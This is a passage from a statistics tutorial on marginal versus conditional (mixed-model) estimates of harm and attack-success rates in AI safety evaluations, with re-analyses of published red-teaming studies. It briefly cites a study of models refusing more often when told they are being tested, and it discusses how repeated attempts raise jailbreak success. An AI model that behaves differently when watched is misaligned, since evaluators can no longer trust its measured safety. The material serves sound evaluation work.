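where A_i is diagonal with entries μ(1 − μ) and R is the working correlation matrix. With an "independence" matrix, all correlations are zero and GEE reduces to ordinary logistic regression. With an "exchangeable" matrix, every pair of responses to a prompt has the same correlation. The software alternates between estimating the coefficients and re-estimating that correlation from the residuals.

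The guess does not have to be right. In the invented data, the correlation is 0.25 between two responses from model A and 0.31 between two from model B, so no exchangeable matrix fits exactly. As Stata Press explains, the marginal coefficients are consistent anyway, and a better guess only makes them more precise. The standard errors come from the "sandwich" formula,

Var = B⁻¹ M B⁻¹, with B = Σ_i D_iᵀ V_i⁻¹ D_i and M = Σ_i D_iᵀ V_i⁻¹ r_i r_iᵀ V_i⁻¹ D_i,

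where r_i = Y_i − μ_i are the residuals of prompt i. The formula adds up a prompt's residuals before squaring them, so errors that go in the same direction within a prompt accumulate instead of cancelling.

Every prompt in the example has the same ten slots, so GEE returns exactly the plain averages, with α = −2.62 and β = 0.72, or an odds ratio of 2.05. GEE and the plain averages differ when prompts have different numbers of responses. For a single rate, GEE with an exchangeable correlation ρ gives a prompt with n responses a weight of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.3, a prompt with 50 responses counts 1.4 times as much as a prompt with five, compared with ten times as much in the plain pooled average.

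If the evaluator draws extra samples from prompts that have already produced a harmful response, the pooled rate is too high, and GEE reduces the error without removing it. Stata Press notes that GEE is inconsistent when the chance that a response is missing depends on other responses in its cluster. A correctly specified mixed model, fitted by maximum likelihood, does not have this problem as long as the sampling decisions depend only on labels already in the data.

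*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used generalized estimating equations (GEE) to study whether models refuse more often when told that they are in a safety test. The researchers sent 199 harmful prompts to four models in six languages under five framings, for a total of 120 responses per prompt, and treated each prompt's responses as a cluster. Their odds ratios are marginal over prompts but conditional on whichever of model, language and framing the regression includes.

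### Mixed models and their integral

The random-intercept regression of the earlier sections is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Given a prompt's shift u_i, the ten labels are independent, so their joint probability is a product. But nobody observes u_i, so the likelihood averages that product over the distribution of shifts:

The likelihood is L(α, β, σ) = Π_i ∫ [Π_j p_ij^{Y_ij} (1 − p_ij)^{1 − Y_ij}] φ(u; 0, σ²) du, where logit(p_ij) = α + βx_ij + u.

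Here φ(u; 0, σ²) is the normal density with mean 0 and variance σ². For a prompt with no harmful responses, the integral is 0.60 at the true parameter values, close to the observed share of such prompts (121 of 200). The software searches for the values of α, β and σ that maximize the whole product.

The integral has no closed form, so quadrature approximates it with a weighted sum over a few values of u. With many responses per prompt, or a large σ, the integrand becomes a narrow peak that fixed values can miss. Adaptive quadrature moves the values under each prompt's peak. Stata Press advises increasing the number of values until the estimates stop changing.

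The fastest version, the Laplace approximation, uses a single point. It can be very inaccurate when clusters are small and σ is large. In Stata Press's analysis of the toenail trial from the previous section, it estimates the variance of the intercepts at 20.9, compared with 16.1 from 30 points. It also estimates the fixed intercept at −2.52 instead of −1.62, which lowers the typical patient's estimated starting risk from 17% to 7%. The monthly slope barely changes. Stata uses the Laplace approximation by default for crossed random effects, the usual case in safety tests with the same prompts and annotators across models.

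Bayesian sampling avoids the integral. The analyst puts prior distributions on α, β and σ, and the software draws thousands of samples of these parameters and every u_i from their joint posterior distribution. Looking only at the draws of β has the same effect as integrating out the u_i.

Whichever way the analyst fits it, the GLMM's β is conditional.

### Conditional logistic regression

There is another way to estimate the conditional odds ratio, which needs no distribution for the shifts. Take the simpler case of one response per model, and consider only prompts for which exactly one of the two responses is harmful. The chance that the harmful one came from model B is

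odds_B/(odds_A + odds_B) = e^β/(1 + e^β).

The prompt's own odds, e^(α + u_i), appear in both terms and cancel. If β = 1 and exactly one model responds harmfully, that model is B 73% of the time. The estimated odds ratio is the number of prompts that drew a harmful response only from B divided by the number that drew one only from A. With five responses per model, the analyst conditions on T, the prompt's total number of harmful responses. The chance that k of these came from model B is proportional to C(5, k) · C(5, T − k) · e^(βk), where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of five.

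If T is zero, k must be zero, and if T is ten, k must be five. These outcomes have probability 1 whatever β is, so the prompt contributes nothing to the estimate. The method therefore discards 121 of the 200 prompts in the example. The odds ratio is still valid, but somewhat less precise than one from a correct GLMM. A harm rate computed from the remaining 79 prompts would be far too high, because 25% of their responses are harmful, compared with 9.9% in the full set.

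The method gives no rates, because α cancels too. It also cannot estimate the effect of anything that is constant within a prompt, such as the category of harm. However, it avoids the confounding by prompt that can bias a GLMM.

The McNemar test, which Garg and colleagues use to compare two framings within one model and language, also relies only on prompts whose label changed. It therefore has little data when a model refuses nearly everything. Gemma-3-27B refused 91.5% of the 199 harmful Telugu prompts when they didn't mention a test, so at most 17 could switch to refusal.

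An ordinary logistic regression with a separate indicator variable for each prompt gives an inconsistent estimate of β unless each prompt has many responses, because the number of indicators grows with the number of prompts. With one response per model to each prompt, the estimate converges to twice the true value, so an odds ratio of 2.72 would be estimated as 7.4.

### Standardisation

An analyst who has fitted a GLMM can still get marginal rates from it, by averaging its predicted probabilities over a stated population of prompts. This is standardisation. For new prompts from the same population as the 200, it works as follows:

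1. Take the fitted α, β and σ.
2. Set x = 0 (model A) and calculate the harm probability at many values of the shift u.
3. Average those probabilities, weighting each by how common its shift is.
4. Repeat with x = 1 (model B).
5. Compare the two averages as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio.

Five quadrature points are enough to show the calculation:

| Shift u | Weight | Model A | Model B |
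| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5.71 | 0.011 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| −2.71 | 0.222 | 0.12% | 0.33% |
| 0 | 0.533 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 2.71 | 0.222 | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| 5.71 | 0.011 | 84.7% | 93.8% |
| Weighted average | | 6.7% | 13.2% |

More points give 6.8% and 13.0%, the same as plain averaging. The textbook chapter *Marginal versus Random-effects Models* recommends an even simpler method for steps 2 and 3, drawing many random shifts from the fitted normal distribution and taking the mean. If the regression has other predictors, such as harm category, the analyst must also average over their mix in the target population. If the difference between the models varies by prompt, each draw also needs its own slope. To get an interval, the analyst repeats the calculation for every posterior draw of α, β and σ, or for every bootstrap sample of prompts.

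Standardisation is useful when the sampling was uneven, or when the target population has a different mix of prompts from the test. Otherwise, plain averaging gives the same answer.

To estimate rates for the 200 prompts themselves rather than for new ones, the analyst averages over each prompt's own posterior distribution of u_i. For a prompt with no harmful responses in ten, the fitted model predicts a rate of 1.5% for model A and 3.8% for model B, rather than zero. Here too the analyst has to average probabilities, not shifts, since plugging the prompt's average shift into the formula gives only 0.6% for model A.

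### "Estimated marginal means"

Statistical packages make it easy to report the typical-prompt rate as a population average, the error described in the previous section. They convert the fixed part of the GLMM, α + βx, back to a probability (1.8% and 4.7% in the example) and often label the result "estimated marginal means".

The term "estimated marginal mean" comes from the analysis of variance, where "marginal" refers to the margins of a table. An estimated marginal mean for model A averages over the other predictors in the regression, such as harm category, but sets the random effects to zero. The averaging over categories usually happens on the log-odds scale, so rates of 10% and 50% in two equally common categories give a back-transformed mean of 25%, rather than the simple average of 30%.

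The error makes low harm rates look lower and high ones look higher. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 people write 726 adversarial prompts and sent them to four models. They fitted GLMMs with random intercepts for prompts and for the annotators who judged the responses. They also published the raw shares of harmful responses, which ranged from about 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to about 62% for Pixtral 12B. If the combined standard deviation of the intercepts were, say, 2, the back-transformed fixed effects for these two models would be about 4% and 69%.

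Comparing the reported "marginal means" with the raw rates is an easy check. In a balanced design the two should nearly agree. If the means are all further from 50% than the raw rates, the software has probably left the random effects at zero.

### The toenail trial

The toenail trial, which compared the drugs itraconazole and terbinafine, is the classic example of both fits on the same data. *Marginal versus Random-effects Models* gives the coefficients on the log-odds scale:

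| | GLMM | GEE | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept, group A | −1.63 | −0.72 | 2.26 |
| Intercept, group B | −1.75 | −0.65 | 2.69 |
| Monthly slope, group A | −0.40 | −0.14 | 2.87 |
| Monthly slope, group B | −0.57 | −0.25 | 2.22 |

For these data, the attenuation formula predicts a ratio of 2.56.

The two columns nevertheless imply nearly the same average rates across patients. Based on the GEE intercept, an estimated 33% of group A had a badly detached nail at the start. The GLMM gives about 35% when averaged over its random intercepts, but 16% when the random intercept is set to zero. In the chapter, the GEE curves and the averaged GLMM curves are very similar after the first two months.

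Older approximations to the GLMM give estimates between those in the two columns. Penalised quasi-likelihood (PQL) gives a group A slope of −0.29, and marginal quasi-likelihood (MQL) gives −0.17, close to the GEE value. Both replace the model with a linear approximation, and MQL does so around random effects of zero. A coefficient from a "mixed model" is therefore reliably conditional only if the fitting method was accurate.

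Stata Press fits the same trial in four ways and reports the difference between the two drugs' monthly odds ratios:

| Method | Monthly odds ratio, itraconazole | Terbinafine relative to itraconazole (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary logistic, robust errors | 0.84 | 0.93 (0.84 to 1.04) |
| GEE, exchangeable | 0.84 | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.03) |
| GLMM | 0.68 | 0.87 (0.76 to 1.00) |
| Conditional logistic | 0.68 | 0.91 (0.78 to 1.05) |

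Conditional logistic regression discards the 179 of 294 patients whose outcomes never changed, but still gives a monthly trend similar to the GLMM's. Only the GLMM shows a significant difference between the drugs (p = 0.044). It uses more of the data than conditional logistic regression but makes the strongest assumptions, so the evidence for terbinafine depends partly on those assumptions.

### Models that link the coefficients exactly

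Standardising a GLMM gives marginal rates but no marginal regression coefficients. Two kinds of model supply both.

In the marginalised multilevel model of Heagerty and Zeger, the analyst writes the regression for the mean rate, logit(μ) = α_M + β_M x, and adds a separate model for how prompts deviate from it:

logit(p_i) = Δ(x) + u_i.

The software solves for the value of Δ(x) at which the average of p_i over the shifts equals μ, so Δ(x) is not a free parameter. In the example, Δ is −4 for model A, which has a mean rate of 6.8%, and −3 for model B, which has a mean rate of 13.0%. The analyst reports marginal coefficients, as in GEE, but the model has a full likelihood, so it can handle uneven sampling and yield predictions for individual prompts.

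The other kind of model gives the shifts the bridge distribution of Wang and Louis, mentioned in the previous section. Its density is

f(u) = sin(φπ)/(2π[cosh(φu) + cos(φπ)]), with φ between 0 and 1,

and every marginal coefficient is φ times the conditional one. *A generalized linear mixed model for longitudinal binary data* (2011) describes the curve as symmetric, with tails heavier than the normal distribution's but lighter than the logistic's. Its variance is (π²/3)(1/φ² − 1), according to *Bayesian modelling of statistical region- and family-level clustered ordinal outcome data* (2021). A standard deviation of 2 therefore gives φ = 0.67, and a conditional odds ratio of 2.72 becomes a marginal one of 1.96 at any baseline rate.

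With α = −4, the bridge distribution gives mean rates of 6.4% and 11.8%, compared with 6.8% and 13.0% for the normal distribution. An evaluation of modest size could not establish which distribution is right. The main obstacle to using the bridge distribution is practical. When the 2011 paper appeared, no statistical package offered it as a standard option.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is a Bayesian version of the GLMM for AI evaluations. It groups responses by question, questions by subdomain, and subdomains by domain, all within a model under test. Each level has its own shifts on the log-odds scale. Estimates for small groups move towards the average of their level, which makes them more stable when a group has fewer than 20 data points. The institute has released *HiBayES* as a Python package that reads logs from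 Inspect, its testing software.

All of the paper's examples test capabilities rather than harm. In the simplest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model is

correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j), logit(p_j) = d_j, d_j ~ Normal(μ, σ_domain).

The estimates are 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning answers. The HiBayES figure for overall performance is roughly two thirds, midway between the two domains. The two overall figures have different estimands, since the pooled figure weights every question equally and the HiBayES figure weights every domain equally. This description is more accurate than Luettgau and colleagues' statement that the pooled figure overestimates performance.

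This model has no shift for individual questions, so each domain's percentage is marginal over its questions. The overall figure is instead the rate for a typical domain, because it comes from transforming a mean of log-odds.

A second example compares GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks and finds much the same differences as ordinary t-tests. The third tests four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. Most tasks had a success rate of 0 or 1, so Luettgau and colleagues gave each combination of task and settings its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This beta-binomial model, which a later section explains, predicted the data better than the binomial version. The regression also has a shift for each task, so its coefficient for reasoning effort is conditional on the task. But the coefficient is marginal over the extra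 beta variation, because the regression describes the mean of the beta distribution.

Anyone who adapts these models to jailbreak tests should change the priors. In the GAIA model, the standard deviation of the task shifts has a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, which gives a value of 2 or more a probability of less than one in 10,000. Prompts in a jailbreak test may well vary that much. With few responses, such a tight prior would make prompts look more alike than they are and pull the conditional odds ratio towards the marginal one.

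### What breaks each method

The sandwich formula is the method most affected by having few clusters. Stata Press gives a rough minimum of about 42. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of AI models that use tools, clusters its standard errors by model and has 27 clusters. Its regression finds that a neutral prompt multiplies the odds of a violation by 11.5 compared with an ethical one (95% interval 6.5 to 20.1), but the paper calls its intervals approximate because it has so few clusters. Its 174,928 responses do not make up for this. With only four models, as in Garg and colleagues' study, it makes more sense to treat the models as fixed and say that the results apply to those four. A Bayesian GLMM will produce a standard deviation across four models, but the prior will determine much of that estimate.

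Plain averaging counts clusters with no harmful responses as zeros. GEE can also handle them, unless a whole condition has no harmful responses. A regression with an indicator for each cluster cannot, because the best-fitting log-odds for such a cluster is minus infinity. *Lumen-bench* therefore dropped three of its 30 models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which had no harmful outcomes. The remaining 27 are a reasonable basis for the odds ratio, but an average rate computed from them would leave out the safest models.

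A GLMM can fail in a similar way when an outcome is nearly universal. Judd and colleagues set aside two outcomes because almost every response had them, and a coefficient for one of these has a standard error of more than six million. Li and Ding recommend a weakly informative prior on the fixed effects, which keeps the estimates finite.

Work by McCulloch and Neuhaus, cited by Stata Press, shows that regression coefficients change little when the assumption of normal shifts is wrong. The typical-prompt rate is more sensitive to this assumption. In the invented data, the typical prompt is probably one of the 121 with no harmful responses, and ten responses are too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.01%. The figure of 1.8% therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the normal curve. If half of those 121 prompts could never produce a harmful response, the fitted typical-prompt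 rate would be an artefact, while the mean rates of 6.8% and 13.0% would still match the observed shares.

Finally, a GLMM assumes that responses are independent once the shifts are known, and an AI judge can violate this assumption even when the tested model does not. Li and Ding had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate 30 research proposals in one session, 200 times in random order. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. They account for this by adding the previous rating to the regression. In a safety evaluation, it is simpler to have the judge label each response in a fresh context.

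## How far apart are the two in published safety evaluations?

Several safety evaluations publish both raw rates, which are marginal, and mixed-model coefficients, which are conditional, so a reader can calculate the difference between the two kinds of estimate. In the tables, "computed" marks a figure calculated this way rather than reported in the study.

### ChatGPT's website against its API

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compares OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant on the public ChatGPT website with the same model on the programming interface (API) that developers use. The researchers asked 401 multiple-choice questions: 198 from BBQ, which tests social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. On both the website and the API, they asked each question three times with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 responses in total. The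 study measures correct answers rather than harmful ones, but marginal and conditional rates are calculated the same way.

With search off, the website got 85.9% of SafetyBench responses right and the API got 88.5%. From these two rates:

- The odds are 0.859/0.141 = 6.09 for the website and 0.885/0.115 = 7.70 for the API.
- The marginal odds ratio is 6.09/7.70 = 0.79.
- The risk ratio is 0.859/0.885 = 0.97.

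The GLMM, which has a random intercept for each question, gives an odds ratio of 0.53 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.92). In the paper's words, the website is "roughly half as likely" as the API to answer a given question correctly.

An odds ratio of 0.53 means that the website's odds of answering a given question correctly are roughly half the API's, but its probability of doing so usually is not. If the API answers a question correctly 99% of the time, the website does so 98.1% of the time. If the API is right 50% of the time, the website is right 35% of the time. "Half as likely" is roughly accurate only for questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, for example when 5% falls to 2.7%. Over all the questions, chat responses are 97% as likely to be correct as API responses. Describing the result as "half as likely" therefore treats an odds ratio as a risk ratio, and a reader who forgets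 that it refers to a given question will also mistake a conditional effect for a marginal one.

The paper does not report how much the questions vary, but the gap between the two odds ratios implies a value. On the log scale they are −0.234 and −0.638, a ratio of 2.73. By the attenuation formula, this ratio is √(1 + 0.346σ²), so

σ = √((2.73² − 1)/0.346) = 4.3.

The same calculation works for other comparisons in the paper:

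| Comparison | Correct | Risk ratio (computed) | Marginal odds ratio (computed) | GLMM odds ratio (reported) | Implied σ (computed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyBench, website vs API, no search | 85.9% vs 88.5% | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 4.3 |
| SafetyBench, website vs API, search | 84.4% vs 80.6% | 1.05 | 1.30 | 2.15 | 4.6 |
| SafetyBench, API, search vs no search | 80.6% vs 88.5% | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
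| BBQ, website vs API, no search | 79.1% vs 81.9% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| BBQ, API, search vs no search | 77.8% vs 81.9% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 3.4 |

The three SafetyBench rows agree closely with each other, as do the two BBQ rows. This is expected if each benchmark's model has one fitted σ and the gaps come from ordinary non-collapsibility. The agreement doesn't show that σ is right, since every row of a benchmark depends on the same fit.

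These values are imprecise. The published rates have one decimal place, so rounding allows any value from 4.1 to 4.5 in the first row. The formula is also least reliable when σ is large and the rates are far from 50%. Averaging the logistic curve over normal shifts directly, instead of using the formula, gives a σ of about 4.8 for SafetyBench and 3.6 for BBQ. With a σ of 4.8, the typical SafetyBench question has a 99.8% chance of a correct answer through the API and 99.6% through the website, so halving the odds lowers the chance by 0.2 percentage points.

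The gap is even wider in a regression on both benchmarks together, which puts the odds of a correct answer 4.7 times as high on SafetyBench as on BBQ. With the API and no search, the raw rates (88.5% on SafetyBench and 81.9% on BBQ) give an odds ratio of 1.7. The 4.7 compares a typical question in one benchmark with a typical question in the other. It cannot describe a change for any particular question, because no question belongs to both.

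### Do repeated runs support so large a spread?

The three repeated runs provide a check that does not depend on the GLMM. If a question has a chance p of being answered correctly, three independent runs give a mixture of right and wrong answers with probability 3p(1 − p). If every SafetyBench question had the API's average chance, 88.5%, then 31% of questions would give mixed results, but only 6.4% did. For the website, the expected figure is 36% and the observed figure is 12.3%. Most questions are therefore almost always answered correctly or almost always answered incorrectly, as a large σ implies.

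These figures also give the intraclass correlation ρ of the labels, which is one minus the ratio of observed to expected mixtures. It is 0.79 for the API and 0.66 for the website. For a small effect, the marginal log odds ratio is the conditional one times 1 − ρ, whatever the distribution of the shifts. The marginal effect estimated from the repeated runs is therefore between 21% and 34% of the conditional one, compared with 37% (0.234/0.638) from the GLMM. On BBQ, the estimates are about 30% from the runs and 43% from the GLMM.

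So the questions vary even more than the fitted models imply. A likely reason is that the GLMM gives each question a single intercept for all four combinations of route and search. A shared intercept cannot represent a question that the website reliably gets right and the API reliably gets wrong.

The paper's figures on disagreement show that such questions exist. With search off, two API runs of a SafetyBench question gave different answers 4.3% of the time, and two website runs did so 8.2% of the time. One API run and one website run differed 10.3% of the time. For right-or-wrong answers, the excess of the last figure over the average of the other two is the mean squared difference between a question's two probabilities:

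0.103 − (0.043 + 0.082)/2 = 0.041, with a square root of 0.20.

The two routes thus typically differ by about 20 percentage points on the same question, although their averages differ by only 2.6. A constant shift of −0.638 in the log-odds cannot do this, because it never moves a probability by more than 16 points. Using the website instead of the API must help on some questions and hurt on others. (The disagreement rates are themselves uncertain by several points, and a few SafetyBench questions have more than two options.)

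This weakens the paper's finding that the route had a significant effect on SafetyBench (p = 0.025). The GLMM assumes the effect is the same on every question, but a paired comparison doesn't, and the same disagreement rates give its standard error. A question's two observed accuracies, each based on three runs, have a mean squared difference of about 0.061, so with 203 questions the standard error is √(0.061/203), or 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the 2.6-point difference is then −0.8 to 6.0 points.

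### "Estimated marginal means" in a red-teaming study

The multimodal red-teaming study by Van Doren and Ford is closer to an ordinary jailbreak test. Its 17 annotators supplied 47,408 harm ratings. In the GLMM, the intercept variance is 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for annotators, so the combined standard deviation is √4.10, or 2.02.

The study reports "estimated marginal means" as probabilities. GPT-4o's mean is −2.64 on the log-odds scale, and its reported probability is just the inverse logit of that number, 1/(1 + e^2.64) = 0.067. The same is true of the other three models. The software left both random intercepts at zero, which is the error described in the previous section.

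Dividing each log-odds value by √(1 + 0.346 × 4.10) = 1.56 before converting it to a probability gives an approximate average over prompts and annotators. The next table shows the results for each model and type of prompt. The raw rates come from a later paper by the same group, which gives them to three decimal places.

| Model and prompt type | Raw rate | Reported "marginal mean" | Averaged over random effects (computed) |
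| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, with image | 7.0% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, text only | 14.3% | 4.9% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o, with image | 8.4% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 30.1% | 19.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus, with image | 45.4% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus, text only | 31.9% | 21.3% | 30.2% |
| Pixtral 12B, with image | 61.2% | 69.7% | 63.0% |
| Pixtral 12B, text only | 63.6% | 73.3% | 65.7% |

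The reported means differ from the raw rates by as much as 11 points, and for Claude Sonnet 3.5 with images they are less than a quarter of the raw rates. Averaging over the random effects brings every cell within about two points of its raw rate, so those effects account for nearly all of the discrepancy.

In all eight cells, the raw rate is still slightly closer to 50% than the computed one. The prompt variance of 3.67 excludes differences between prompts that the regression captures with fixed effects for attack strategy, type of harm and how the prompt used the image. The reported means for the attack strategies imply an extra variance of about 0.5, and including it closes part of the gap.

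Switching between marginal and conditional estimates changes comparisons between models more than it changes the rates themselves. In the GLMM, the log-odds difference of 4.46 between Pixtral 12B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 86. The raw rates, 62.4% for Pixtral and 10.7% for Claude, give an odds ratio of 14 and a risk ratio of 5.8. All three ratios come from the same ratings, and a headline of "86 times" would badly mislead readers who took it to mean that Pixtral produces harm 86 times as often.

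Averaging over models on the log-odds scale adds a further distortion. The reported means are 23.6% for text-only prompts and 13.5% for image prompts, an odds ratio of 2.0. The raw rates are 35.0% and 30.3%, an odds ratio of 1.24. Prompt and annotator variation explains only part of this gap, since it would reduce the odds ratio from 2.0 to about 1.56. The rest of the gap arises because text-only prompts, compared with image prompts, raise GPT-4o's log-odds by 2.4 and lower Qwen VL Plus's by 1.0. In percentage points, those effects are closer in size, at +22 and −14, so they cancel more fully in the raw rates.

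Later papers can also present typical-prompt rates as if they were raw rates. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports tests of the four models' successors on the same prompts. Its results section gives GPT-4o an attack success rate of 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text only, while its appendix gives 9% and 30%. The 6.7% is identical to the earlier study's estimated marginal mean for GPT-4o. The 72% for Pixtral 12B with images and the "below 0.03" for Claude Sonnet 3.5 also match the earlier means, so some numbers in the results section appear to come from the wrong table. This affects the comparison between model generations, which is the paper's main subject. Next to GPT-5's 27%, a rate of 6.7% would suggest a fourfold increase, but the raw rate rose from 19% to 27%. The paper's own figure for the change (+8 points) correctly uses the raw rates.

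### English and Spanish prompts

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, ran 363 of these scenarios in US English and Mexican Spanish, each with and without an image. Nine annotators per language produced 52,272 ratings, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack. The researchers fitted a Bayesian GLMM with crossed intercepts for scenarios and raters. The paper reports a scenario standard deviation of 1.74 for attack success but does not give the rater standard deviation.

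This paper publishes raw rates and conditional odds ratios without converting the fixed effects into probabilities, so it avoids the error in the earlier study. The English results are:

| Comparison | Raw rates | Risk ratio (computed) | Marginal odds ratio (computed) | GLMM odds ratio (reported) | Formula's prediction of the marginal (computed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixtral Large vs Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.5% vs 11.3% | 4.5 | 8.0 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
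| Qwen Omni vs Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.2% vs 11.3% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 vs Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% vs 11.3% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Pixtral Large vs Qwen Omni | 50.5% vs 31.2% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

The last column applies the formula with σ = 1.74 to the GLMM odds ratio, and its predictions are fairly close. The formula shrinks the odds ratio too little in the two rows that involve Pixtral Large, whose rate is near 50%, where attenuation is strongest. Including the missing rater variation would also make the predictions somewhat smaller.

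For Pixtral Large, one contrast shows a larger gap between the marginal and conditional estimates than scenario variation would explain. The GLMM gives text-only prompts 1.77 times the odds of image prompts, while the raw rates, 44.4% and 38.1%, give an odds ratio of 1.30. For most rates, scenario variation with a standard deviation of 1.74 would turn a marginal odds ratio of 1.30 into a conditional one of 1.45. Something else in the model must account for the rest, but the published tables don't show what.

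The paper's most important finding is that Pixtral Large was more vulnerable than Qwen Omni in English but less vulnerable in Spanish. The Spanish odds ratio of Pixtral Large to Qwen Omni is 0.78 in the GLMM and 0.85 from the raw rates (32.0% for Pixtral Large and 35.6% for Qwen Omni). Because the reversal also appears in the raw rates, it cannot be a product of the random effects.

Ford and colleagues also say that the choice of scenario explains more of the variation than the choice of model. The coefficients support this, since the standard deviation on the log-odds scale is about 1.0 across the four models and 1.74 across scenarios. The scenario variance is therefore nearly three times as large.

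### Reported standard deviations

The gap to expect in a new evaluation depends mainly on how much its prompts vary. The next table lists the values from the studies above and from *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often models with web search pick up planted false content. Its clusters are 56 obscure topics, each with nine responses.

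| Study | Cluster | Standard deviation | Marginal log odds ratio as a share of conditional (computed) | An odds ratio of 2 becomes (computed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, SafetyBench | Question | 4.3 (computed) | 37% | 1.29 |
| The same, BBQ | Question | 3.6 (computed) | 43% | 1.35 |
| Van Doren and Ford | Prompt | 1.92 | 66% | 1.58 |
| Ford and colleagues, *Same Model* | Scenario | 1.74 | 70% | 1.62 |
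| Ford and colleagues, *Alignment Drift* | Prompt | 1.52 | 74% | 1.68 |
| Guerra and colleagues | Topic | 1.38 | 78% | 1.71 |

The marginal log odds ratio is about a fifth smaller than the conditional one at the bottom of the table and less than half as large at the top, so no standard correction would suit every safety benchmark.

The two sets of multiple-choice questions likely come first because each question has a fixed answer that a model has usually either learned or not, which pushes p_i towards 0 or 1.

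A result stated as a difference in rates needs no correction, because its meaning does not depend on σ. For example, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, paired 313 harmful requests with different images. On the model Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the relation between image and request lowered the attack success rate by 0.119.

The standard deviations are not strictly comparable. The *Alignment Drift* fit did not fully converge, and the paper describes it as a model of attack success in one place and of five-point harm ratings in another. The three red-teaming studies had only one response per prompt and model, which many annotators rated. Their prompt intercept captures only the effect a prompt has on all the models in common. If some prompts work on one model and fail on another, the spread across prompts for any single model is larger than the table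 shows, as it was for the SafetyBench questions.

Covariates are a larger problem, because a random intercept measures only the variation that the other predictors leave unexplained, while a marginal odds ratio averages over all of it. In a regression by Guerra and colleagues, who varied the tone of the user's question, excited questions have 1.69 times the odds of success of sceptical ones (1.30/0.77), conditional on the topic. With a standard deviation of 1.38, the formula predicts a marginal odds ratio of 1.50. The raw counts give 1.32, from 57 successes in 168 responses to excited questions and 47 in 168 to sceptical ones.

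The missing variation is in a fixed effect. The researchers placed the planted pages on sites of high, medium or low visibility, and the 15 topics on low-visibility sites produced no successes in 135 responses. The coefficient for visibility absorbs this large difference between topics, so the standard deviation of 1.38 does not include it. The shrinkage in the table therefore applies to an average over clusters with the same covariates. The gap between conditional odds ratios and raw rates will be wider in studies with strong predictors that differ between prompts.

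## What happens to the rate when each prompt is tried many times?

A user who gets a refusal can send the same request again. If prompt i gives a harmful response with probability p_i, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Averaging this over prompts gives

ASR@k = average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

With k = 1, this is the mean rate. With more attempts, it also depends on how the p_i are spread around the mean.

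### Two models with a 5% rate

Suppose two models each give harmful responses 5% of the time. With model A, every prompt has an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds on 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% of prompts. Model B always complies with 5% of prompts and never with the others, so ten attempts still succeed on only 5%.

No distribution with a 5% mean can give a figure outside this range. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k is steep at first and then flattens, so spreading the p_i out around a fixed mean m always lowers the average. ASR@k therefore lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. For two attempts, the shortfall from the upper limit is exactly the variance:

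ASR@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − Var(p_i).

The same Var(p_i) makes two responses to one prompt correlated. Each further attempt makes the rate depend on a higher moment of the distribution, so at large k the mean and variance are no longer enough to determine it.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case similar to models A and B. It tested two defences on the open model Gemma-2-9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. In the first, the model checks the request before answering, which stopped 99.8% of attempts. In the second, a separate classifier screens requests, which stopped 95.6%. The harm rate per response was therefore about 20 times as high with the classifier. Yet at least one attempt succeeded on 12 requests under the self-check and on 10 under the classifier, which is no real difference. The classifier's roughly 440 failures were all on ten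 requests, about 44 each, while the self-check's 20 or so were spread over twelve. If all requests had been equally easy to break, 18 would have been broken at least once under the self-check and 99 under the classifier.

The running example (α = −4, σ = 2, no attack) lies between the extremes:

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR@k | 6.8% | 30% | 69% | 93% |
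| Mean rate put into the formula | 6.8% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Typical-prompt rate put into the formula | 1.8% | 17% | 84% | 100% |

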